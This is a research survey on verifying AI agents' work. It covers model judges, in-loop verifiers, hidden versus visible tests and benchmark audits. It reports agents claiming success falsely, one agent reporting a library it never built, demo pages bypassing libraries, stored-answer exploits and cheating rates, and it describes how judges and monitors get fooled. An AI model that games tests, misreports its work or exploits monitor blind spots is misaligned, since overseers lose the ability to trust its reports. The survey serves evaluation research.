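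Many companies have no hidden oracle for their agents' daily work. An obvious substitute is a second language model that reads the record of each run and judges whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench with five different prompts and measured AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best score was 0.64, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Giving the judges the full task specification, which even the agent didn't have, did not raise the best score.

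The judges seem to have relied on the agents' own claims. They rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, whatever the outcome. When Advani asked them to compare false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted a problem, they consistently picked the honest failures as more suspicious. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, they treated a long list as a sign of success, and the best score was 0.54.

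Simple statistical classifiers did much better. They counted words in the messages, or actions in AppWorld, and learned which ones went with false success. An AppWorld agent fitted the pattern if it repeatedly looked through payment records, changed nothing and then reported success. On tasks they hadn't seen, the classifiers scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. Reviewing the 10% of tau2-bench runs that the classifier ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking, but half the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

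The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, since the classifiers had trained on runs with known outcomes from the same benchmark. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and applied it to the shop, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly above the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, one version recovered to about 0.8. In practice, those labels have to come from a hidden oracle or careful human review, so a classifier can extend a small amount of hidden grading but can't replace it.

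Newer language models may also be better judges than the ones Advani tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check individual claims in coding agents' reports against the record of the work. When asked simply to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When given a procedure based on the kinds of error the researchers had found earlier, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These percentages were measured against human labels, and the model may share some of the labellers' mistakes.

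In Ghosh, a judge using Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 special cases from the final reports alone, while fixed rules applied to the record of the agent's actions caught 27. The judge's task was easier than in Advani, because every report contained a confession. The judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

A judge like this works when the agent knows about the problem and mentions it. The agent that converted the prices in the shop's database could not report the 312 wrong amounts because it never saw them. A careful judge might spot the mishandled comma in the script, but somebody has to compare the database with the correct amounts to find out how many prices were wrong.

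## Experiments that change who judges the work

Comparing agents' checks with hidden grading shows how often the two disagree, but not what would have happened if someone else had judged the same agent while it worked. Three experiments from 2026 come closer to answering this by keeping the agent the same and changing who decides whether its work is good enough.

### Three gates for a signup page

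In each cycle of Park and Choi's signup experiment, an agent proposed one change to the pages, and a gate accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the software restored the last accepted version. The first gate accepted any change that the agent had made and explained. The second was a stronger language model, which read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Park and Choi instructed it to reject by default and warned it that decorative additions can make a page heavier and reduce signups. The third gate accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

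Each gate controlled three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but signups didn't rise in 56% of them.

| Gate | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest signups reached | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

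The signup figures are averages over three runs, and the pages started at 33.3. The third gate's 0% is true by definition, because that gate rejects every change that doesn't raise signups. The other two percentages were measured, and every change counted in them reduced signups.

One run under the first gate shows how the losses came about. The agent made six changes in a row and judged each one an improvement. It first removed two steps from the signup process, wrote a clearer landing page and removed a verification step, and together these changes raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added a line about other customers, an email field on the landing page and a named testimonial. Marketers commonly recommend these additions, but each one lowered signups, which ended at 91.

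The model used as the second gate was more selective. It rejected six of the ten changes that brought no gain, but also three of the eight that helped. With so few changes, this modest skill could be luck. It approved a restyled top section with a list of benefits, and signups fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites for supposedly breaking some links, though they would have added 15 and 16 signups. The model could measure a page's weight and word count, but had no way to find out how much either mattered to the simulated visitors.

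This may seem unfair to the model because Park and Choi made up the formula that decides how the visitors behave. They reply that real websites are similar, because most of the ideas that experts liked failed to help in published experiments, about two-thirds by some reports. That makes the direction of the result plausible, but the exact rates depend on the formula. The third gate also had an advantage on this measure, because the simulator chose that gate's changes and then measured its final score.

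One of the three model rejections scored as wrong may have been right. The model objected that removing email confirmation would bring in unverified signups, which the simulator counts the same as verified ones.

### When the judge can see what counts

Park and Choi also tested the gates on a task where they expected the model to do well. The pages had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The score was the number of requirements met. Every gate received the list, and anyone could check whether the requirements were met by reading the files.

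The share of the model's accepted changes that brought no gain fell from 44% to zero. When the agent's own claim decided which changes were accepted, the share was still 50%, because the first gate never compared the claim with the list. These mistakes did less harm than those in the main task. The agent kept polishing the wording after the pages met all five requirements, but this did not change the score.

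In an earlier version of the experiment, the model's rate on this task was 17%. The software had been cutting off part of the model's input and leaving out the agent's changes. After a repair, the rate was zero. So a model can judge this kind of work well if it is given the criteria and all of the relevant evidence. Signups don't meet the second condition because they happen outside the files.

A variant of the third gate told the agent only whether its change had been accepted. Final signups averaged 110.0 (range 104 to 122), close to the 113.0 (range 92 to 130) with full feedback. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding harmful changes, although three runs can't rule out a smaller benefit from showing the agent the numbers.

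### The deployment behind the experiment

The idea for the experiment came from a real consumer website that an agent had run for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The agent judged its own cycles, and a cycle counted as complete if it produced a new way of analysing the business. It evaluated 57 cycles and passed all of them. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero.

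The agent noticed that nothing was improving, but this observation counted as a new analysis, so the cycle passed. The operators then switched to an outside check that looked for real results, and in the next cycles the agent began releasing changes instead of writing analyses. But the operators changed the judge and the definition of success at the same time. An outside judge that still rewarded analysis might also have passed all 57 cycles. Park and Choi present the case only as motivation, and nobody else can check it because they anonymised the website.

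The controlled experiment is also small, with one agent model, one main task and three runs per gate. One run under the first gate ended at 91 and the worst run under the third gate ended at 92, so the order of the final scores could change in a larger study.

Another weakness is that Park and Choi never froze their preregistration, the document in which researchers fix their predictions before they see the results. The preregistration counted an accepted change as a mistake only if signups stayed exactly the same. By that definition all three gates score 0%, because the changes that the first two wrongly accepted all reduced signups. Park and Choi switched to counting harmful changes, which makes more sense, and they disclose the switch and report both versions. Still, the result is better read as a first exploration than as a test of a fixed prediction.

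### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta ran ten coding agents on the much larger BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests, with eight attempts at each chain. An attempt succeeded if the code passed every hidden test still in force after the last request. On average the agents completed 51% of the chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Agents completed about 95% of requests of the same kind when each was given on its own, starting from the developers' code.

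Most of the drop from 95% to 51% comes from compounding a small chance of failure over 20 requests, so it doesn't show that one mistake leads to another. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each of 20 independent requests would complete them all without a failure 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents did so in 39% of attempts. The rest of the 51% are chains in which an agent failed something but had fixed it by the end.

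To test that, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same later request on top of earlier code written either by the developers or by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until the hidden tests passed. Across eleven models, the success rate on the later request averaged only 1 percentage point lower on the agents' code, and was never more than 3.6 points lower. Agent-written code therefore seems to be a good enough base once it has passed hidden tests. The comparison excludes requests for which the agent never passed the tests.

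They then let agents continue from a request they had failed without noticing. The table shows how often the next request failed its own new tests, so the earlier error isn't counted twice.

| Code beneath the next request | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code after a pass | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| The agent's code after an unnoticed failure | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
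| The developers' code, for the same requests as in the row above | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

Unnoticed failures seem to make later work worse, but comparing the first two rows exaggerates the effect, because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. The third row corrects for this by using the same requests. The remaining difference is 19 points for Kimi K3, 15 for GPT-6 Astra, and about 9 for Fable 5, though the margin of error for Fable 5 includes zero.

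The most common first failure in a chain was that the agent broke something that already worked. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, which are pieces of Python code that modify a function. It sensibly checked the project's history for older behaviour it needed to preserve, found that the decorators were new, and wrongly concluded that it was free to redesign them. The agent had written them itself for an earlier request, in a conversation it could no longer see, and the redesign broke two of that request's hidden tests.

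### One message from outside

Next, Cuadron and Gupta tested how little information an agent needs from an outside check. After a failed request, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it got one chance to repair its work. Five models repaired 29% to 45% of their failures this way.

After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 6% of the time for the three models in the table. After an unsuccessful one, it failed 23% to 28% of the time, about as often as with no message. Some of this difference probably arises because the failures that agents can repair are also milder. However, starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message didn't help, so the agents needed to know that something was wrong.

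Sending the message after every failed request in a chain raised average completion from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points depending on the model, and for three of the ten models it was too small to distinguish from chance. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of attempts in which an agent broke a test that had been passing, because an agent that doesn't know what is wrong may change something that already worked. Each chain also took 47 to 294 more model calls.

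GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failures after one rejection without details, and 54% to 59% after up to eight. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rejections without details. Changing the software around the agent did not help. On 58 of the chains, four models ran in three other agent programs, and none of the models completed more chains than it did in the original program.

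### Could another agent send the message?

The message in this experiment came from the hidden tests, which most users of coding agents don't have. Cuadron and Gupta therefore asked each of the ten models to review 2,180 finished pieces of code without knowing who had written them. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, and nearly always did.

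The models reviewing the code were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Seven of the models were too lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 42% to 58% of the correct code. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the right one in only 19% of the pairs.

The GPT models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong code (68% to 82%) than of other models' wrong code (37% to 52%), which fits the older finding that model judges favour their own writing.

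The 53% probably understates how useful reviewers are in ordinary work. Agents had already submitted all of the wrong code as finished, so it contained few mistakes that an agent could easily spot. Some of the code may also have been correct. A model that examined 4,787 failures in the main runs attributed 795 to the hidden test, and a reviewer would have been right to accept such code. Neither point explains why the strict reviewers rejected so much code that passed every test.

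### A verifier that works alongside the agent

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, had more success with a reviewer that must produce evidence. One model turns the task description into a list of requirements without seeing the agent's work or explanations, so the agent can't influence it to set an easier goal. A second model looks for requirements that are missing or too strict. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result. The verdict comes from an ordinary program rather than a model's overall opinion, and a check that crashed or couldn't run never counts as a pass.

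The system can check work after the agent finishes or while it is still working. In the second case, the agent submits claims during the task, and the verifier sends back any it can disprove, with a counterexample. On two of the three benchmarks in the experiment, an agent that tried to stop without the verifier's approval had to continue, up to three times for each final claim.

Sun and colleagues ran the same agent with and without this verifier. They scored the results with the benchmarks' own tests, which played no part in the feedback. The agent attempted command-line tasks, difficult mathematics problems from FrontierMath, and CyberGym tasks, which require finding an input that crashes a vulnerable program.

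| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it | Only without | Only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 6 | 16 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 3 | 11 |

If the verifier made no difference, a split as uneven as 16 to 6 would happen about 5% of the time. Across all three benchmarks the split is 30 to 9, and one that uneven would happen only about 0.1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

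In one mathematics problem, the agent at first reached the same wrong number with and without the verifier. The number differed from the right answer by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier showed by algebra that the number couldn't be right, and the agent corrected it. Both used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the correction didn't come from a more capable model. The verifier had a different job and started from the task instead of the agent's solution.

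Runs with the verifier also took roughly ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues had no comparison group in which the agent worked alone for that long. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computing time.

Chance may explain some of the six command-line tasks that the agent solved only without the verifier, because each task ran only once in each condition. But a verifier can also do harm by rejecting correct work. In a separate test on finished runs, it rejected a correct video program because the program imported `sys`, a standard Python module, while the task named only three other libraries. An agent given this feedback might waste time on it or break working code.

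The verifier also passed some wrong work. In one task, the agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The agent ranked the documents incorrectly, and the verifier approved its answer because it matched the agent's own recorded ranking. A stronger model used as the verifier did not approve it. In another case, both models approved a failed database repair after checking it against the database the agent had modified.

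In another case, the verifier was right and the benchmark's tests were wrong. The task was to compute a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector faster than a standard library. The agent used a shortcut for 2×2 matrices that loses precision when the entries differ enormously in size. The benchmark passed it because its tests tried only one ordinary matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the answer was wrong. The agent's own stress test had found a failure of this kind, which the benchmark missed, but the agent kept the shortcut anyway. Sun and colleagues describe this as the agent gaming the benchmark, though it could also be an ordinary bug that the agent left in for speed.

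### Why a verifier in the loop can't be the final oracle

Letting a verifier decide the final result is a problem because the agent has already used the verifier's answers. This holds even if the verifier improves the agent's work and sometimes catches what the official tests miss.

Suppose the evaluators of the price migration know the correct amounts for only 500 randomly chosen orders out of the 48,210. The agent's script gets 312 amounts wrong, and about three of these will be among the 500. If a verifier points out those three while the agent is working, the agent may discover that the script mishandles commas and repair it. Or it may correct the three amounts by hand and leave the other 309 as they are. The verifier passes the work in both cases, and checking the same 500 orders again at the end would find nothing. A check of 500 other orders, which the agent has heard nothing about,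 would very probably find the problem:

1 − (1 − 309/47,710)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

This can happen even with an honest agent, if it treats the verifier's list of problems as complete.

A pass/fail verdict tells the agent less than a list of errors, but the agent can still retry until it passes. In BOBA-Bench, the hidden tests both triggered the messages and decided whether the chain was complete, so some of the rise from 51% to 59% could come from code that passes those tests but is wrong in other ways. The effect is probably small, because the message named no tests and allowed only one repair. In the signup experiment, the simulator selected every change under the third gate, so the final count can't show whether the changes exploited a flaw in the simulator. The gain from 63 to 73 tasks is better evidence on this point because it comes from tests that gave the agent no feedback.

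False alarms are also less harmful from a verifier in the loop than from a final oracle, as long as they are infrequent. Cuadron and Gupta sent false alarms to two models and found that rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points. The agents rechecked their work, and in about 98% of these cases it still passed afterwards. Rejecting one correct submission in two removed most of the benefit of the messages. If a final oracle wrongly fails one correct result in ten, those errors count in the score because the agent gets no second chance.

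Evaluators who want both should keep some checks out of the feedback and use those to decide the result. What the verifier found can still matter if someone disputes the verdict. The matrix on which the 2×2 shortcut failed is good evidence for an adjudicator, because anyone can run the code on it again. The verifier's approval is much weaker evidence, because the agent kept working until the verifier approved.

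## Experiments that change which tests the agent can see

The agents in BOBA-Bench could not run the hidden tests. Many developers instead give a coding agent the test suite and tell it to keep working until everything passes. The agent may then pass those tests without doing the task. Several experiments have studied this by changing which tests an agent can run, read or edit.

### A component library with and without the tests

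In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a React interactive data table as a reusable Angular library with the same behaviour. React and Angular are both frameworks for building web pages. The agents had the working original as their specification. Both ran in GitHub's Copilot software, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

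Each of the oracle's 222 tests compares one behaviour of the new table with the original's. A library has no visible behaviour until a page uses it, so the tests operate a demo page in a browser. Some agents had no access to the tests. Others could run them as often as they liked and saw the name and result of each test, but not its code. Half of these agents also had instructions describing the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Each model made three attempts in each condition.

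Ma and colleagues then audited four features of every table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each one, they checked whether the demo page used the library or had its own copy of the behaviour.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Parts that bypassed the library, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
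| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries but left out 33 to 74 of the behaviours. They checked their work with unit tests, which run small pieces of code in isolation and don't click on anything. One agent decided against testing in a browser because "the unit tests cover the logic", and its library failed 33 of the hidden tests.

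Eleven of the twelve agents with access to the tests ran them, and all eleven finished with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of those runs, the demo page bypassed the library for at least one part, and the library either had unused code for that part or had none. One GPT-5.5 agent put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines and created no library, but reported that it had implemented one. The twelfth agent never ran the tests and built a library that passed 161 of them, much like the agents without access.

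Ma and colleagues confirmed the audit by replacing parts of the libraries with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing to the score. The same change to a Claude library made 12 of the 29 fail.

The task told every agent to deliver reusable parts and not a single large demo, so the seven runs broke the instructions. Ma and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents never saw the test code. The oracle tested the wrong object because it accepted any demo page the agent supplied, and it would have had this weakness even if the agents had never been able to run it.

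The agents without access delivered no demo pages, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each of those agents' libraries. In those runs, the score did depend on the library. Evaluators could write the demo pages for every run, but the contract would then have to specify how a page calls the library. Otherwise, someone would have to write an adapter for each agent's design, as Ma and colleagues did.

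The study covers one task, two models and 18 runs, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. The instructions without the warning also lacked some other guidance, so the table can't isolate the warning's effect. The audit also didn't count every loss. All three Claude agents without access wrote their own tests and prepared the library for publication, while none of the six with access did either, even when their demo pages used the library throughout.

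### Open, read-only and hidden tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) had already varied access to the tests differently. It altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, the specification might require a function to return 2 for some input, while the altered test accepted only 3. The agents had instructions to give the specification priority over the tests, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut that violated the specification.

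GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of contest problems with the same kind of alteration. These rates come from an older generation of models and don't measure how often an agent takes shortcuts when an honest solution exists.

Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests on the bug-fixing tasks. When the tests were hidden, the pass rate on the altered tasks fell to almost zero. This was nearly inevitable, since an agent is unlikely to meet a false expectation it can't see. The result on the original, unaltered tasks is more informative. Agents solved fewer of these without seeing the tests, because they use tests to learn what their code should do as well as to check it.

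Read-only tests restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, which had been the main shortcut for the Claude models. An agent could still write code that recognised a particular test and treated it specially.

Other changes reduced shortcuts without hiding tests from the agent. When agents could stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's shortcut rate on bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. On contest problems, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Agents seem less likely to work around a bad test when they have an honest way to report it.

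### The gap between visible and held-out scores

Evaluators can also give the agent some tests and hold others back. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets of tests.

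Zhao and colleagues subtract one pass rate from the other:

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

In one database, the agent had written separate code for each feature. The grouping code couldn't find a column that came from a joined table, so queries that combined grouping with a join failed. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap (Δ) of 65 percentage points.

Agents could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the gap between their visible and held-out scores grew with task length, which Zhao and colleagues measure in lines of the reference solution. Each tenfold increase in length added about 27 points to the gap at the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. Zhao and colleagues give 28 points in their abstract without saying that the figure describes the worst runs, although the average gap grew too. The largest gap was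 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", using "reward hacking" to mean passing the tests without meeting the developer's intent. But deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected, and most of the failures were like the database's. The held-out tests are also harder, so an honest agent of limited ability will have a gap too, and weaker models did have larger gaps. It seems safer to read Δ as how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work, whatever the reason.

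Selecting versions by their visible test scores can preserve a program that doesn't work, as one deliberate exploit shows. The agent's task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. Partway through, it had a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The software managing the attempts kept this later program because it selected versions by their visible score.

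To try to narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, some about as hard as the held-out ones, and left the held-out set unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Better visible tests seem to help when the agent can build the right thing but doesn't know that it has to. Giving the agent more time didn't reliably close the gap either.

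The main models in these experiments, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, date from around the start of 2026. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current models may do better on the same tasks.

### A model judge in place of held-out tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, reached a less favourable conclusion about held-out tests. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and left the rest in files the agents could read and edit. Language models also read each problem and the submitted code and judged whether the agent had taken a shortcut. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

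On the problems with fair tests, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and, as far as Gabor and colleagues know, missed no cases. They saw only minimal improvement from adding the held-out tests. However, the comparison of judges is based on 12 confirmed cases, and people checked only a sample of the solutions that no method had flagged.

Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test:

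| What the reviewers found | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as stored answers | 7 |
| A rule of thumb that doesn't solve the problem in general | 3 |
| An honest attempt that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest attempt that missed an unusual case | 1 |

The last four solutions were incomplete, so an outcome oracle should fail them, even though they would count as false alarms in a search for dishonest agents. The finding that held-out tests add little therefore applies to catching shortcuts, and much less to grading.

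The held-out tests also wrongly passed three solutions by Claude Sonnet 4. These solutions used a rule of thumb that happened to work on every test, visible and held-out, but a reader of the code could see that it wouldn't work in general. For short programs like these, a model judge is a useful addition to hidden tests.

Contest problems are an easy case for such a judge because the problem statement is precise and all the relevant code fits in one file. The checklist task in Park and Choi's signup experiment was similar, and there too a model judged well once it had all the files. Gabor and colleagues expect larger projects to be harder.

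Evidence from larger projects supports that expectation. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, Claude models that monitored other agents caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on bug fixes in real projects. The monitors accepted some agents' claims that their shortcuts kept the code compatible with older versions. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a 2026 collection of 517 agent records in which GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates it published in July 2026 as lower bounds because its model monitor may have missed cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

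Newer judges may do better. GPT-6 Astra did well at checking coding agents' reports, but that involves comparing a claim with a record, which is a different task from finding a shortcut in a large program. The 2026 results so far don't support replacing held-out tests with a judge for programs that large.

### How often current models take shortcuts

Hiding the tests matters more if agents would misuse them. Two sets of figures from late 2026 suggest that whether they do depends heavily on the model.

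In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The tasks fall into ten categories, including mathematics, office work, coding and board games. Most tasks make clear that the agent should do its own work, but also contain a trail to something it shouldn't use, such as another person's answer. Deliberately following the trail counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but finding it doesn't.

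The overall cheating rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. An agent's behaviour in one category was a poor predictor of its behaviour in the others. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and in every office task. Adding a reminder to work independently often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with it.

The spread also depends on which models are compared. On 22 September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported cheating rates ranging from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. Anyone who saw only those figures would have concluded that every leading model cheats about half the time or more.

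The other figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Reward-hacking rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Fakti.bg, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*). Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, but it pays for the public ones itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

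Three models appear in both sets under the same name and version:

| Model | Phan and colleagues | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had a far lower percentage than the other two on both tests, which is some evidence of a real difference. The percentages aren't comparable between tests, because the two tests count different things. Phan and colleagues mostly count attempts to use forbidden material. They also give a tenth of the weight to how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion, which involves no forbidden material. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing other boundaries. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

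Neither figure gives the rate of false passes. An agent may try to cheat and still fail the task. It may also copy a correct answer, which an oracle that checks only the outcome will pass even if the tests are hidden. Evaluators therefore also have to keep the answers out of reach and check the record of the run for attempts to find them. Even a clean record proves little about an agent's honesty elsewhere. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

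### What hidden tests still miss

Hiding tests prevents one kind of false pass, because an agent can't fit its work to tests it never sees. The program with the stored answers passed almost every visible test and no held-out ones. In the earlier calculation, hiding the tests raises the oracle's detection rate *d* for work fitted to the tests, but not for mistakes that no test would expose.

Suppose the evaluators of the price migration had a hidden list that covered only orders below 1,000.00, and so included none of the 312 prices with a comma. Hiding the list prevents an agent from copying the amounts and skipping the conversion. But an honest agent whose script stops reading each price at the comma would still pass, with 312 wrong prices in the database. The evaluators would catch this mistake only if they added larger orders to the list. Hidden tests in published benchmarks can have similar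 gaps.

Hiding every test can also make agents do worse, as the unfinished table libraries and the lower scores on Zhong and colleagues' original tasks suggest. Evaluators can avoid some of this loss by giving the agent read-only tests for individual features and hiding tests that combine them. For the migration, they could give the agent the correct amounts for a few hundred orders of every size, including some with commas. They would then grade the work on the other orders, using their own queries rather than a report page the agent built.

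## Audits: when the oracle itself is wrong

The best reason to override an oracle is that the agent was right and the test was wrong. Audits from 2026 show that this can happen in some of the best-known benchmarks, and more often than their builders expected. Auditors have also found many tests that pass incorrect work, an error that an agent's developers have little reason to report.

### A function that the task never named

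One example involves pyreverse, a program included with the Python code checker Pylint. It draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, the variable `a` had the hint `str` and the default value `None`, and the user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

The developer who added this feature wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import the function by that name, which appears nowhere in the user's request. An agent could add the types to the diagram correctly and still fail, because the test file would stop with an import error before checking anything.

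The task belongs to SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes many others like it. In an audit published in February, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

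| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check for things the task didn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The `get_annotation` test is narrow, while the tests for one SymPy task are wide. The task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in the same function. Its description mentions only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the bug it described and still failed.

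OpenAI found faults in 59% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, or about 16% of all 500. It chose problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason a model would fail, so the 59% rate probably doesn't hold for the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher than 16%, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. But models tend to solve those more often, so most of their tests must accept at least some solutions.

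Even 16% is a lot for a benchmark that OpenAI created to get rid of such tests. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems in 2024, so careful validation before release evidently isn't enough to catch them all.

### Faulty tests and faulty patches

A test that rejects some correct solutions may still be right about a particular patch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed AI-written patches for three of the SWE-bench projects. Their review included 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 problems. They found valid patches for only one of those problems.

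This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because METR checked whether a problem's tests had actually rejected a correct solution, while OpenAI checked whether they could. METR's sample is also so small that the true rate could be almost 20%. Its reviewers were strict, approving only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had accepted, so they may have turned down some AI patches that worked but were untidy.

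Still, the case for overriding the oracle becomes strong when a capable agent faces many faulty tests. Suppose an agent solves 80% of 1,000 tasks correctly. The tests for 160 tasks fail every solution, while the rest pass all correct solutions and fail 95% of incorrect ones. The oracle then fails 320 runs, of which 128 are correct. If the self-check has the error rates that Luo and colleagues measured, it passes 190 of those 320 runs, and 116 of the 190 (61%) are correct. Overriding the oracle would therefore correct 116 mistakes and introduce 74, which is consistent with the earlier break-even calculation.

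Repairing the faulty tests would still work better than letting the agent's self-check override them. It would correct all 128 false failures, including the 12 that the self-check also wrongly failed, and almost all of the wrong work would still fail.

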